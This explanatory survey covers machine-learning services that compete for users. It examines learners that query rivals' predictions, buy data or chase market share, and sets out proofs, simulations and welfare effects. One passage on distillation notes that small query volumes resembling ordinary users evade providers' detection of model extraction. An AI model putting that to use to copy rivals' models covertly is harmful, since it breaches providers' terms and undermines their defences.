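Developers of language models already commonly query a known leader. Narang and colleagues give the example of Alpaca, whose developers trained it on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

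The fourth situation is the most surprising, because every model may be overspecialised. In the example with learners A and B, A could use B's correct prediction of 10 as the label for users with features (0, 1), and end up with the model (1, 10). Taking the median of both models' predictions would instead give A a label of 5 for these users and reduce its loss on them only from 100 to 25, so the learner needs to know which model's predictions to use.

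That knowledge may be hard to get. In the market that proves Theorem 2, x has the same distribution in both groups, so learner 1 can't infer a user's favourite from their features. It would need some other record of which service each user prefers. It could still query learner 2 as the market leader, since learner 2's whole-population risk is only 1.

### The guarantee

For squared loss, Narang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − κ, a learner that uses this method has a whole-population risk of at most a constant times

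(1 + 1/p)·ε + B + λ‖θ*‖² + (1 + 1/p)·(G/λ)·√(log(1/κ)/n)

No single model can avoid the ε in the first term. The factor 1 + 1/p reflects the influence of the learner's own users, which dominates when p is small. The second term is the error in the labels taken from rivals' predictions, which more queries cannot remove.

The third term comes from the penalty on large weights, which does more harm when the best single model, θ*, needs larger weights. The fourth comes from having only n stored examples. It shrinks as n grows. A stronger penalty also reduces it, because a model with small weights can't closely fit the random variation in a small sample. G depends on the size of the features, answers and starting models.

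With enough queries and a suitable λ, the proof gives an upper bound of 6B + (6 + 2/p)ε. If the learner knows users' preferences, B is at most ε, so the bound is 14ε at p = 1 and 32ε at p = 0.1. These bounds are loose, but without querying there is none. They also hold for any habit share and at every resting state, so they cover the habit shares below one half that Theorem 2 leaves open.

The number of queries the proof requires grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by about 16, but the experiments needed far fewer. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes, a similar guarantee depends on the square root of the label error instead of B, so better labels lower that limit more slowly.

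### What the experiments found

Narang and colleagues ran markets on three datasets, using linear models as the learners. Five learners predicted employment from 38,221 Alabama census records, five predicted film ratings for as many people and films as in Su and Dean's test, and nine judged whether Amazon reviews from nine product categories were positive. For the census and film data, a clustering algorithm grouped users with similar features, and each group had its own favourite learner. For the reviews, each product category had its own favourite. Accuracy and error always refer to held-out data from the whole population.

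Without querying, when h = 0.3 and the starting models were random, some learners were much less accurate than a single model trained on everyone's data. In one census run, the worst learner was right about 47% of the time, roughly the same as random guessing, while the single model was right about 79% of the time.

The researchers then set h to 0.7 and let one weak learner query its rivals. Its results improved in every situation they tested:

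| Whom the learner queried | Census accuracy, before and after | Film-rating error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's favourite | 60%, 78% | 6.2, 3.5 |
| The market leader | 55%, 75% | 5.1, 3.1 |
| All models, taking the median | 52%, 77% | 4.7, 3.1 |
| One model trained on all the data | 79% | about 3 |

The "after" figures come from the higher values of p. In the first census test, accuracy rose steadily with p, with a noticeable gain already at 0.2, and reached 78% at 0.8. (The experiments updated the models on batches of users and averaged over those who picked each learner, so a learner's own data had a weight of 1 regardless of its market share.) The census test set was only 1% of the records, or about 380 people, so the standard error of an accuracy of 78% is about two percentage points. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gain of 18 points is much too large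 to be sampling error.

The learner needed very few queries. On the census task, its accuracy averaged over ten runs was about 68% with five stored examples, 78% with 50 and 79% with 100. Fifty examples are about one for every 760 people in the data. Learning from so few queries is easier here because the models have only 16 features and the rivals return probabilities, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers. We can't infer much from this result about how many queries a large language model would need.

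Narang and colleagues also sent some of the learner's queries to a random rival instead of the user's favourite. Moderate noise of this kind reduced the benefit only slightly on all three datasets. When two learners on the census dataset queried at once, one rose from 60% to 78% and the other from 66% to 79%, while the remaining learners hardly changed.

A last test replaced the linear census models with small neural networks that had one hidden layer of 64 units. Some networks again became overspecialised, and querying brought a weak network's performance close to that of one trained on everyone's data. This test used only three runs per setting.

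### Rivals may refuse

Many AI companies forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but objects to competitors using it to copy a model's abilities. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 similarly distinguishes distillation as a research technique from the large-scale copying of American models of which it accuses six Chinese companies.

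Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities. Narang and colleagues' learners would be harder to notice because they made at most 1,000 queries each, using inputs that resemble those of ordinary users. According to *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers, monitoring for unusual queries fails against such inputs.

Providers can also defend themselves by restricting what a service returns or by altering its outputs to make them less useful for training, according to *Watermark Basins* (2026). Altered outputs would increase B, the label error in the guarantee. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) says these defences are still at an early stage.

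A service that learns from its rivals' predictions without being detected may still be breaking its contract with them, and perhaps in future the law. A committee of the US House of Representatives has unanimously advanced a bill against the theft of American AI models. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that the bill's definition of model extraction relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which often ban conduct that poses little risk. The definition could also cover a small service that queries its rivals' models to correct its blind spots.

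Blocking such queries can leave users worse off. In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) model an established firm and a newcomer that buys the firm's outputs as training data. Each user's payoff from a model is its quality times the user's sensitivity to quality, minus its price. The newcomer's model improves with more data but never matches the original. Sen and colleagues show that users can be better off with distillation than if the newcomer had to buy more expensive or lower-quality data elsewhere. If regulators can detect distillation, a large enough fine stops it, but the established firm can then charge monopoly prices.

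In that model, everyone agrees which service is better, so neither firm can specialise. Under Narang and colleagues' assumptions, a learner that combines several specialists' predictions can learn a better model for the whole population than any of the specialists has.

### Copied errors and convenient assumptions

A learner that trains on a rival's predictions also copies the rival's mistakes. Suppose learner A, with the model (1, 0), treats B as the market leader and collects B's predictions for all users. B's model, (0, 10), predicts correctly for B's own users but predicts 0 for A's users, whose correct answer is 1. With p = 1 and no penalty on large weights, A's model moves to (0.5, 10). A's average loss over the population falls from 50 to 0.125, but its loss on its own users rises from 0 to 0.25.

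The median helps only if most of the queried models are right. Models that have trained on each other's outputs may share an error, and the median then passes it on. The stored labels also go out of date, because the rivals are queried only at the start. Narang and colleagues leave repeated querying for future work. They warn that learners that keep training on each other's changing models could become unstable, much like models that degrade when trained on their own outputs.

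The simulated habits may exaggerate both the problem and the benefit of the remedy. Clustering gives people with similar features the same favourite, which causes overspecialisation. It also makes a user's favourite predictable from their features. Real loyalty may depend more on price, advertising or what friends use. If so, each service's loyal users would be more varied, but it would be harder to know which rival to query about a given person.

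The film test makes another generous assumption. It describes each person by 16 numbers calculated from the film ratings, and the querying learner has these numbers even for people who never used it. A real service would rarely know so much about a rival's customers.

The proofs cover only linear models, including models that are linear in suitably chosen features. For deep networks, there is no proof that the method converges or that its limit on risk holds, and the only direct evidence is the small-network test.

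### What users may lose

Querying rival models doesn't harm users if one model can serve everyone and the rivals' predictions are correct, as they are when model A queries model B only about B's own users. If no single model can serve everyone, querying can deprive users of a good service they depend on.

The market used to prove Theorem 2 is an example of this. If learner 1 queries learner 2 with p = 1 and no penalty on large weights, learner 1's slope moves from 9 to about −0.90, because its own users have a weight of only 0.01. Its whole-population risk falls from 99 to 0.99, almost exactly that of the best single model. But the loss for the 1% of users who favoured it rises from 0 to 98. Switching would not help them, since learner 2's model is even worse for them, so experienced loss over the whole market rises from 0 to 0.98.

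A smaller p would protect these users better, and Narang and colleagues suggest it for a learner whose priority is its existing customers. In their experiments, they report accuracy only for the whole population, so we can't tell whether the weak learners' own users gained or lost from the querying. Sen and colleagues note that their measure of users' benefit leaves out the harm that may result when models become alike. Kwon and colleagues studied markets where learners buy data instead of copying predictions, and found that more uniform models can lower the quality users experience.

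## Learners that buy data: better models, worse results for users

Rivals' predictions are easy to collect but may be wrong. A learner can instead pay users for their data, which includes the correct answers. Kwon and colleagues simulated markets in which learners bought data this way. The purchases made the average model more accurate on the whole population but also made the models more alike. As a result, the quality users experienced fell in most settings.

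### How a purchase changes who gets the data

The simulation adds purchases to the classifier markets of Ginart and colleagues. Each of 18 learners starts with a small random sample of users and a budget, and one user's data cost one unit. Each round goes as follows:

1. A user sends a query to all 18 learners.
2. Each learner works out a probability for every possible answer. If it is uncertain enough and has money left, it offers to buy the user's data.
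3. If any learners make an offer, the user picks one of them at random, however accurate their models are, and that learner pays one unit.
4. If nobody makes an offer, the user chooses by the softmax rule.
5. Only the chosen learner receives the correct answer and updates its model.

Kwon and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that offers a discount to a driver unlike its existing customers so it can collect data on how that person drives.

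The learners measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one answer and highest when it assigns every answer the same probability. A learner makes an offer if the entropy is at least 30% of its maximum. With two possible answers, this happens when the model's top answer has a probability below about 95%.

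Every round still gives one example to one learner, so purchases change which learner gets the data but not the total amount. With the largest budget, 400 units each, the learners can buy in up to 7,200 of the 10,000 rounds. In those rounds, users pick at random among the buyers instead of by quality. This resembles a larger random share in Su and Dean's model, since each learner gets a more representative sample of users. Any improvement in the average model therefore comes from a better mix of data.

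Real purchases can also add data. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering organisations free daily usage if they shared their inputs and outputs, according to its *Good News! Extended*. Eligible organisations can currently get up to 1 million free tokens (small pieces of text) a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of that in the lower usage tiers, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. By default, OpenAI does not use business customers' data to improve its models, so the offer can bring in data from existing customers that no learner would otherwise have trained on.

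### What the purchases did

Besides experienced quality, Kwon and colleagues measured average model quality and diversity. Average model quality is the mean accuracy of the 18 models on the whole population. To measure diversity, they calculated the share of learners giving each answer for each user, then averaged the entropy of those shares over users. Diversity is zero if all learners always agree and log 2, or about 0.69, if they always split evenly between two answers.

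The seven datasets included Adult Income, Postures and FashionMNIST from the earlier simulations, and also insurance records, handwritten digits and photographs. The learners were logistic models or small neural networks, and each started with 50 to 200 examples. Kwon and colleagues tried budgets of 0, 100, 200 and 400, and selectivities of 0, 1, 2 and 4. They ran each market 30 times.

They then switched off purchases and tested the final models on 3,000 new users, who all chose by the softmax rule. The fall in experienced quality therefore does not come from users accepting a discount to use a worse service.

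| Measure | Market | Budget 0 | Budget 200 | Budget 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model quality | Postures, s = 4 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.464 |
| Experienced quality | Insurance, s = 2 | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.814 |
| Diversity | Adult Income, s = 4 | 0.371 | 0.270 | 0.187 |

The rows come from different markets, so they do not show the size of the trade-off in any one market. On every dataset, however, average quality rose and diversity fell whenever users were at all selective.

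Experienced quality fell in most settings. At s = 0, however, users choose at random, so experienced quality equals average model quality and rises with it. Buying data had little effect on the models in this setting because random choice already gave every learner a fair sample.

For Adult Income, a diversity value of 0.371 is equivalent to slightly more than two of the 18 learners disagreeing with the rest about every user, and 0.187 is equivalent to fewer than one disagreeing. Without purchases, two learners had become good at recognising one income class at the expense of the other. With a budget of 400, all 18 were about equally good at each class.

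### Why similar models can serve users worse

Suppose three models are each right for 70% of users, and their errors are independent. All three fail for only 0.3³ = 2.7% of users, so if users could always spot a correct model when there is one, 97.3% of them would get the right answer. Now replace these models with three that are each right for 80% of users but always give the same answer. Each model is better, but users gain nothing by choosing among them, so only 80% get the right answer.

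| Selectivity | Three independent 70% models | Three identical 80% models | Three independent 80% models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 82% | 80% | 89% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 96% | 80% | 99% |
| Perfect choice | 97.3% | 80% | 99.2% |

The last column shows that users would gain from the extra accuracy if the models stayed different.

Kwon and colleagues derive a formula that explains the pattern. Let Z be the share of learners that are right for a given user. Under softmax, each correct learner has a weight of eˢ and each wrong one a weight of 1, so the user gets a right answer with probability

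Z·eˢ / (Z·eˢ + 1 − Z)

Experienced quality is the probability that a user picks a correct learner, averaged over all users. With 18 learners and s = 4, that probability is 0 if no learner is right, 76% if one is, 98% if nine are and 100% if all are. The first correct learner therefore helps a user far more than the other 17 combined. When learners become alike, they tend to be right and wrong for the same users. Users who already have a correct learner gain little from more of them, while the rest are left with none to choose. In the simulations, larger budgets increased the share of users for whom almost every learner was wrong.

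Diversity, as Kwon and colleagues define it, is only a rough guide to whether users benefit. On a task with ten possible answers, 18 learners could give many different answers that were all wrong, so diversity would be high without helping the user.

Real models usually fall somewhere between making independent errors and agreeing completely. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers on the same data from different random starting points. A single network was right 77% of the time, and a perfect chooser among the four was right 90% of the time. If the networks' errors had been independent, the chooser would have been right 99.7% of the time. Lee and colleagues also found that training the networks to differ raised a perfect chooser's accuracy significantly.

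### A theorem with a missing term

Kwon and colleagues also give a condition under which better models lead to lower experienced quality. Their Theorem 1 compares two sets with the same number of models, where the second set has the higher average quality. It states that users do worse with the second set if

- selectivity is above a certain threshold, and
- the variance of Z in the second set is at least a certain fraction of the variance in the first.

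The variance of Z is high when models succeed and fail together. If k models with accuracy A always agree, Z is either 0 or 1 and its variance is A(1 − A). If their errors are independent, the variance is only A(1 − A)/k.

The condition as stated is too weak. When comparing the three independent 70% models with the three independent 80% models at s = 4, the theorem requires the 80% models to have a variance of at least 0.036. Their variance is 0.053, so users should do worse with them than with the 70% models, but they do better (98.5% versus 96.2%).

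The proof in the appendix contains a term that is missing from the theorem. With that term, the second set needs a variance of at least 0.123 in this example. The identical 80% models meet this condition, with a variance of 0.16, but the independent ones do not. The corrected result supports the explanation, but it only compares two given sets of models. The evidence that buying data makes learners alike comes from the simulations.

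### What the simulated users know

Kwon and colleagues gave 30% of users a random label, in both the training and the test data, to represent randomness in what customers want. With two possible answers, a random label is wrong half the time, so about 15% of all labels are wrong. Even an excellent model can therefore be right only about 85% of the time. Yet experienced quality on the insurance data was 87.5% when the learners bought no data.

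Users could do better than the best possible model because their choices depend on the right answer, as in the Stanford simulations, and here that includes the random part of the answer. When the learners disagree, a user with a random label still tends to pick a learner whose answer happens to match that label. Even if nine learners always answered "yes" and nine always answered "no", experienced quality at s = 2 would be 88.1%, higher than in the insurance market.

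How much this matters depends on what the random labels represent. If they are real tastes that the features fail to capture, people benefit from finding a service whose predictions happen to match them, and data purchases reduce that benefit. If they are recording errors, matching them has no value, and the measured fall in experienced quality overstates the harm.

The noise also affects the purchases. With two possible answers, a well-calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, would never be more than about 85% confident, so it would offer to buy every user's data until its budget ran out. Kwon and colleagues intended their rule to pick out informative users, but on these datasets it may have mostly assigned users to learners at random for the first few thousand rounds.

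In their robustness checks, the results were broadly the same when

- six learners made an offer at any level of uncertainty, six at 30% of maximum entropy and six at 60%;
- half of the learners had only half the budget of the others; or
- there were nine or 12 learners instead of 18.

The first check is less informative than it looks, because the entropy of a two-answer prediction is already 61% of its maximum at 85% confidence. Even the most cautious buyers would therefore have sought almost everyone's data if their models were well calibrated. None of the checks changed the amount of noise, let purchases add to the total supply of data, or let users refuse a discount from a poor service.

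### When buying data should help users

In the table of three models, the result reverses when selectivity is below about 0.78. Users then do better with identical 80% models than with independent 70% models, because they choose the right model too rarely to benefit from the variety.

Buying data can also help users when the original models are few and weak. With three independent models that are each right 40% of the time, even a perfect chooser gets a right answer only 78.4% of the time, so users would be better off with identical models that are right 80% of the time. But with 18 such independent models, a perfect chooser would fail only about once in 10,000 times. Weak models therefore hurt selective users mainly when there are few of them or they tend to make the same mistakes.

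A third case is a person who uses one service for many tasks. If the three independent 70% models fail on different tasks, someone who switches between them can reach 97.3%, but someone who pays for only one subscription gets 70%, however carefully they choose it. That person would do better with three identical 80% models.

Research on routers, programs that choose a language model for each query, shows how hard it is to benefit from variety. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* is a 2026 paper on how to evaluate them. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) cites average scores from a benchmark with 33 models:

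| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| Always the best single model | 68.0 |
| By the best router | 71.9 |
| By a perfect chooser | 91.6 |

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best were still 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a perfect chooser, and the best router achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain over the best single model. The paper concludes that routers mostly learn which models are good on average, not which will be right on a particular query. People who choose an assistant by its general reputation may have the same problem. They may do better than a router if they can compare answers or already know roughly what a good answer looks like.

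Variety also matters less when one model is nearly always right. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports a test of three language models in which the best one solved 96.1% of problems. Choosing the best model for each problem would have raised that to about 98%, so making all three identical to the best one would lower even a perfect chooser's score by only about two percentage points.

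Language models may also have less diversity to lose than the independent models in the example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies made them.

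A user who needs a right answer cares only whether models are wrong at the same time, not whether their wrong answers match. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

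### Whether firms would buy this way

The simulated learners buy data to reduce their own uncertainty, without considering what rivals have bought. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) points out that two firms that buy the same consumer data end up targeting the same customers and reduce each other's profit, whereas firms that buy different data can serve different groups. That gives firms a reason to avoid purchases that make their models alike. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, similarly finds that competition can favour models that differ from their rivals, even if the differing models do worse on a benchmark.

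Better data may not benefit even the firm that pays for them. In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) used criminal-justice records to simulate firms that take turns choosing models to win the most users. In one two-firm market, the firm that moved second used 21 features of each person while its rival used nine. The second firm's market share was about 12% lower than if it had also used nine. When the better-informed firm moved first, extra features usually raised its share. The result shows that a more accurate model need not attract more users, although these firms bought more information about each person rather than data on more people.

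Evidence from car insurance, Kwon and colleagues' motivating example, also suggests that data purchases can benefit customers. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a US programme in which drivers could let an insurer monitor their driving in return for a discount. They estimate that it produced large gains in both profit and welfare. But unlike the simulated users, who accept every offer, many drivers were reluctant to join, so the insurer had to offer large discounts.

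Unlike the simulated learners, the insurer could also set a driver's price from that driver's own record, which can help the driver even if the insurer's predictions for everyone else stay the same. Jin and Vasserman estimate that forcing the insurer to make the data public would leave consumers worse off, because the insurer would have less reason to pay for monitoring. Their welfare measure includes prices and discounts, which experienced quality leaves out.

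## Learners that aim for market share: when better features leave users worse off

The learners so far have all tried to predict well. Some only retrain on the users they have, and others pay for data to reduce their own uncertainty, but none accounts for what its rivals offer. A company that earns money from every user might instead choose the model that attracts the most users. Research on this kind of learner leaves out the training-data loop by letting every learner study the whole population, so none has a biased sample and they differ only in their incentives. The main measure is experienced loss, which can rise when every learner gets better features.

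### Winning users instead of predicting well

In the interval example, two learners that retrain on their own users settle at 0.25 and 0.75. If each learner instead maximized its number of users, the left-hand one would move right. It would keep the users near 0, who have no better option, and at 0.5 it would attract everyone below 0.625. The right-hand learner would move left for the same reason. Both at 0.5 is the only pair of positions where neither can gain users by moving. Experienced loss is then 0.083, the same as with a single learner and four times as high as with two retraining learners. The economist Harold Hotelling used this reasoning in 1929 to explain why competing shops cluster together.

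A Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. It is pure if everyone makes a definite choice, and mixed if some choose at random with fixed probabilities.

*Best Response Regression* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2017) brought this kind of competition into machine learning. Two learners predict a number for each user, and each learner's payoff is the share of users for whom it is more accurate than its rival. Suppose five flats look alike, but four sell for 1 unit of money and one sells for 6. Predicting the average price, 2, gives the lowest mean squared error, 4. A rival that predicts 1 has a mean squared error of 5 but is closer for four of the five sellers.

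In *Regression Equilibrium* (2019), Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz allow any number of learners. Each user is satisfied with any prediction within their own tolerance of the right answer. Users satisfied with several learners pick one at random. In one example, a learner that minimises squared error satisfies 20% of users, while a rival whose line does not follow the upward trend in the data satisfies 60%.

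They prove that, for any finite sample of users, this game has a pure equilibrium. Give each user a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of learners that satisfy them. A learner that becomes the nth to satisfy a user gains 1/n of that user, and the score rises by the same amount. Every profitable change of model therefore raises the total score, which has an upper limit. With ten learners, the average score cannot exceed 2.93, so if every change adds at least 1% of all users to the learner's share, the market settles after at most 292 changes. If users instead always go to the most accurate learner, a pure equilibrium may not exist.

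### Three learners and two possible answers

Jagadeesan and colleagues ask what happens to users when the features available to all learners improve. They measure feature quality by the Bayes risk, the lowest error any single model can achieve. Their first example has three learners. In it, 60% of users need the answer 1 and 40% need the answer 0. Each user chooses at random among the learners that give the answer they need, or among all three if none does.

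With uninformative features, all users look the same, so each learner gives everyone the same answer. The best single model always answers 1, which gives a Bayes risk of 0.4. But if all three learners answered 1, each would have a third of the market, and one that switched to 0 would get 40%. At the equilibrium, two learners answer 1 and have 30% of users each, while the third answers 0 and has 40%. If one of the first two switched, it would have to share the 40% and would get only 20%. If the third switched, it would get 33%. Every user can find a learner that answers correctly for them, so experienced loss is 0.

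Better features divide the users into two equally large groups. In the first, 60% need the answer 0 and 40% need 1. In the second, 80% need 1 and 20% need 0. The Bayes risk falls to the average of 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.3. Learners can choose their answer for each group separately, and the table checks every possible combination:

| Learners giving the commoner and the rarer answer | 40% need the rarer answer: market share of each learner | Who gains by switching? | 20% need the rarer answer: market share of each learner | Who gains by switching? |
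|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 33% | Anyone (to 40%) | 33% | Nobody |
| 2 and 1 | 30%, 30% and 40% | Nobody | 40%, 40% and 20% | The third (to 33%) |
| 1 and 2 | 60%, 20% and 20% | Either of the last two (to 30%) | 80%, 10% and 10% | Either of the last two (to 40%) |
| 0 and 3 | 33% | Anyone (to 60%) | 33% | Anyone (to 80%) |

One learner still gives the rarer answer in the first group, but none does in the second, because a learner gets more users from a third of the whole group than from all of the 20% for whom the rarer answer is right. No learner is right for those users, who make up a tenth of the population.

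| | Uninformative features | Better features |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average whole-population risk of the three models | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| Experienced loss | 0 | 0.1 |

Selection bias does not contribute to this failure. The badly served users spread evenly over the three learners, so each learner's data includes them, and each learner still attracts more users by answering 1.

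### Why the threshold is 1/k

Let α be the probability of the less likely answer among users with the same features. If all k learners give the more likely answer, each gets 1/k of these users. A learner that switches to the other answer gets all the users who need it, a share of α. So a learner gains users by switching only if α is above 1/k.

When α is below 1/k, no other arrangement is stable either. If all k learners give the rarer answer, each gets 1/k of the users, and one that switches gets 1 − α, which is more. If only some give it, each of them has at most a share of α. If one of these changes to the likelier answer, it shares the remaining users with at most k − 1 learners, counting itself, unless all its rivals already give that answer. In the first case it gets at least (1 − α)/(k − 1), which is more than 1/k, and in the second exactly 1/k. Both are better than α. With two possible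 answers and perfect choice, experienced loss is therefore

average over all users of [α if α < 1/k, otherwise 0]

At exactly 1/k, there are equilibria of both kinds. The formula also implies that the harm is limited. Experienced loss never exceeds the Bayes risk, so users do at least as well as they would with the best single model. They are worse off only relative to a competitive market with worse features. Experienced loss is also always below 1/k, which is 10% with ten learners.

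With two learners of equal reputation, the effect disappears because α is never above one half. Both give the more likely answer, and experienced loss equals the Bayes risk. In one of the Stanford populations, where two thirds of users needed the answer 1, two retraining learners could instead settle permanently on opposite answers. With perfect choice, experienced loss is then 0. The learner answering 0 keeps doing so because its own users need that answer. A learner aiming for market share would copy its rival to raise its share from one third to one half, and experienced loss would rise to one third.

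### Features that improve by degrees

In a second set-up, Jagadeesan and colleagues give each user a single number as a feature. For the 60% who need the answer 1, it is scattered around 1 in a bell curve, and for the 40% who need 0, around −1. A smaller spread makes the two kinds of user easier to tell apart. For three learners, the formula gives:

| Spread (standard deviation) | Bayes risk | Experienced loss |
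|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.399 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.295 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.015 |

When the features are very poor, both answers are plausible for almost everyone, so at least one learner offers each answer. As the features improve, α falls below one third for more people, and learners stop offering them the less likely answer before the features are good enough to show who needs it. The greater accuracy makes up for the lost choice only once the features are very good.

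A third set-up adds features one at a time, up to four. With no features, each answer is right for half of the users, and the three learners between them offer both answers. Experienced loss therefore starts at zero and can only rise when the first informative features are added.

### More answers and unequal reputations

With more than two possible answers, the rule becomes less exact. If more than 1/k of similar-looking users need an answer, where k is the number of learners, at least one learner always offers it. Market shares add up to one, so at least one learner has a share of 1/k or less and would gain by offering that answer if no one else did. No learner offers an answer that fewer than c/k of these users need, where c is the chance that the best single guess is right in the hardest case. With four learners and c = 0.5, an answer is always offered if more than 25% of these users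 need it and never offered if fewer than 12.5% do.

Between the limits, the outcome depends on the other answers. Suppose there are three learners and three possible answers, with 36% of users needing the first answer, 32% the second and 32% the third. At equilibrium, each learner offers a different answer, even though two of the answers are below the 1/3 threshold.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also let reputation decide between two learners that are equally good for a user. Suppose one learner would get 80% of such users and the other 20%. The smaller learner gains by offering the rarer answer whenever α is above 0.2, but the larger one then gains by copying it, since it wins four fifths of the market whenever the two agree. There is no pure equilibrium, and both learners randomise. If w is the smaller learner's reputation, experienced loss is

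(α − w)(1 − w − α) / (1 − 2w)² when α > w, and α when α < w

| α | Two equal learners | Reputations of 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Loss jumps when α falls below 0.2, so better features can hurt users even with two learners. The table also shows that when α is above 0.2, users do better with a dominant learner and a small rival than with two equal learners. This follows from the formula, because the small rival has more reason to differ from its competitor. In the bell-curve set-up and the one that adds features, however, better features always helped users when there were only two learners, whatever their reputations.

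### Five image networks

To test the idea on real data, Jagadeesan and colleagues used 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Five networks already trained on other images (AlexNet, VGG16 and three sizes of ResNet) turned each photograph into a list of 512 to 4,096 numbers. Three to eight learners then competed by choosing linear classifiers that used these numbers. One task was to separate cats, deer, dogs and frogs from the other six classes, which included birds and horses as well as vehicles. Another was to classify the photographs into all ten classes.

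The learners took turns adjusting their classifiers to win more users, until market shares almost stopped changing. In both tasks, the network with the lower Bayes risk sometimes gave users a higher experienced loss.

This shows that the effect doesn't depend on hand-picked probabilities, or on learners that can choose any answer for any input. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice. The researchers measured both kinds of error on the same photographs they used to fit the classifiers, so a lower Bayes risk partly reflects a closer fit to those photographs. Gradual adjustments can also stop where no small change helps but a large one would. And the procedure restarted any learner whose risk over all users exceeded a limit (0.3 in the two-class task), which made very specialised classifiers less likely to remain.

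### What the result depends on

As in the Stanford simulations, users must be able to tell which learner is right for them. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that users can find this out by trying several services. That is more plausible when users have a lasting taste than when they have a one-off question.

We can check how much this matters by giving the users in the three-learner example the softmax rule and working out the new equilibria:

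| Selectivity s | Experienced loss, uninformative features | Experienced loss, better features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Perfect choice | 0 | 0.10 |

Better features help users when selectivity s is below log 4 (about 1.39) and hurt them when it is above. When selectivity is low, too few of the users who need the rarer answer would find a learner that offered it, so all three learners give the more common one. Under Su and Dean's rule, random visitors go to every learner equally, so the 1/k threshold doesn't change. But these visitors receive the average model, which improves with better features, so better features help users overall when their share z is above 3/7.

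The model also leaves out prices, since learners choose only a classifier. In the group where 20% of users need the rarer answer, a learner serving only those users would need to earn 1.67 times as much per user as its rivals to match the revenue from a one-third share. People with unusual needs might pay that much. Learners with identical models might also undercut each other's prices, which would make a niche more attractive. Both would work against the effect.

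All learners also receive the better features at the same time. Jagadeesan and colleagues have in mind several companies adapting the same pretrained model, so that an improvement in that model reaches them all. They leave open what happens when only one company improves. Their learners never run short of data, unlike those in the crowded Stanford markets.

### When unserved users leave

Einav and Rosenfeld later found that better features can also leave users worse off when two equal learners compete. They simulated a market in which users choose at random among the learners that are right for them, as in the line of work that includes the 2017 and 2019 papers, but choose no learner if none is right. They measured welfare as the share of users for whom at least one learner is right, which is experienced quality under perfect choice. In one market with two learners, welfare was 1 when the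 learners could use only two features and 0.84 when they could use all of them. More features had raised welfare before either learner responded to the other.

The results differ because the two models treat users whom no learner serves differently. In the earlier model, these users still pick a learner, so two learners that both give the likelier answer each get half the market. Here they leave, so each learner gets only (1 − α)/2. If 40% of users need the rarer answer, each learner gets 30%, and one that switches to the rarer answer gets 40%. With k learners, switching increases a learner's share when α > (1 − α)/k, which lowers the threshold from 1/k to 1/(k + 1). For two learners, it falls from one half to one third.

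In such a market, a learner can pursue market share with ordinary training methods by giving each example a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + number of rivals that are right for this user)

A user counts in full if no rival serves them, and half if one rival does. The learner needs to know how many rivals are right for each user, but not how the rivals' models work. Einav and Rosenfeld therefore suggest that regulators encourage companies to make their models public.

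They tested this on income data and two sets of criminal-justice records. All learners started with the same model, the most accurate one they could find, and then took turns retraining with the weights. The market settled within two rounds. With linear models, welfare rose by 17% to 52% with two learners and by 23% to 64% with six, depending on the dataset. Competition left users much better off than a market of identical models, though better features could reduce the benefit.

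These gains call for the same caution as the Stanford ones, because they help only people who know which learner to believe, and people don't choose among learners for a prediction about their own criminal record.

The least accurate learner could also win the largest market share. In a market with three learners, the one that moved first won 36% of users, although it was right for less than half of the population. It was the only learner that was right for 28.5% of people. The other two were more accurate but shared almost all their users. With only two learners, moving second was usually better.

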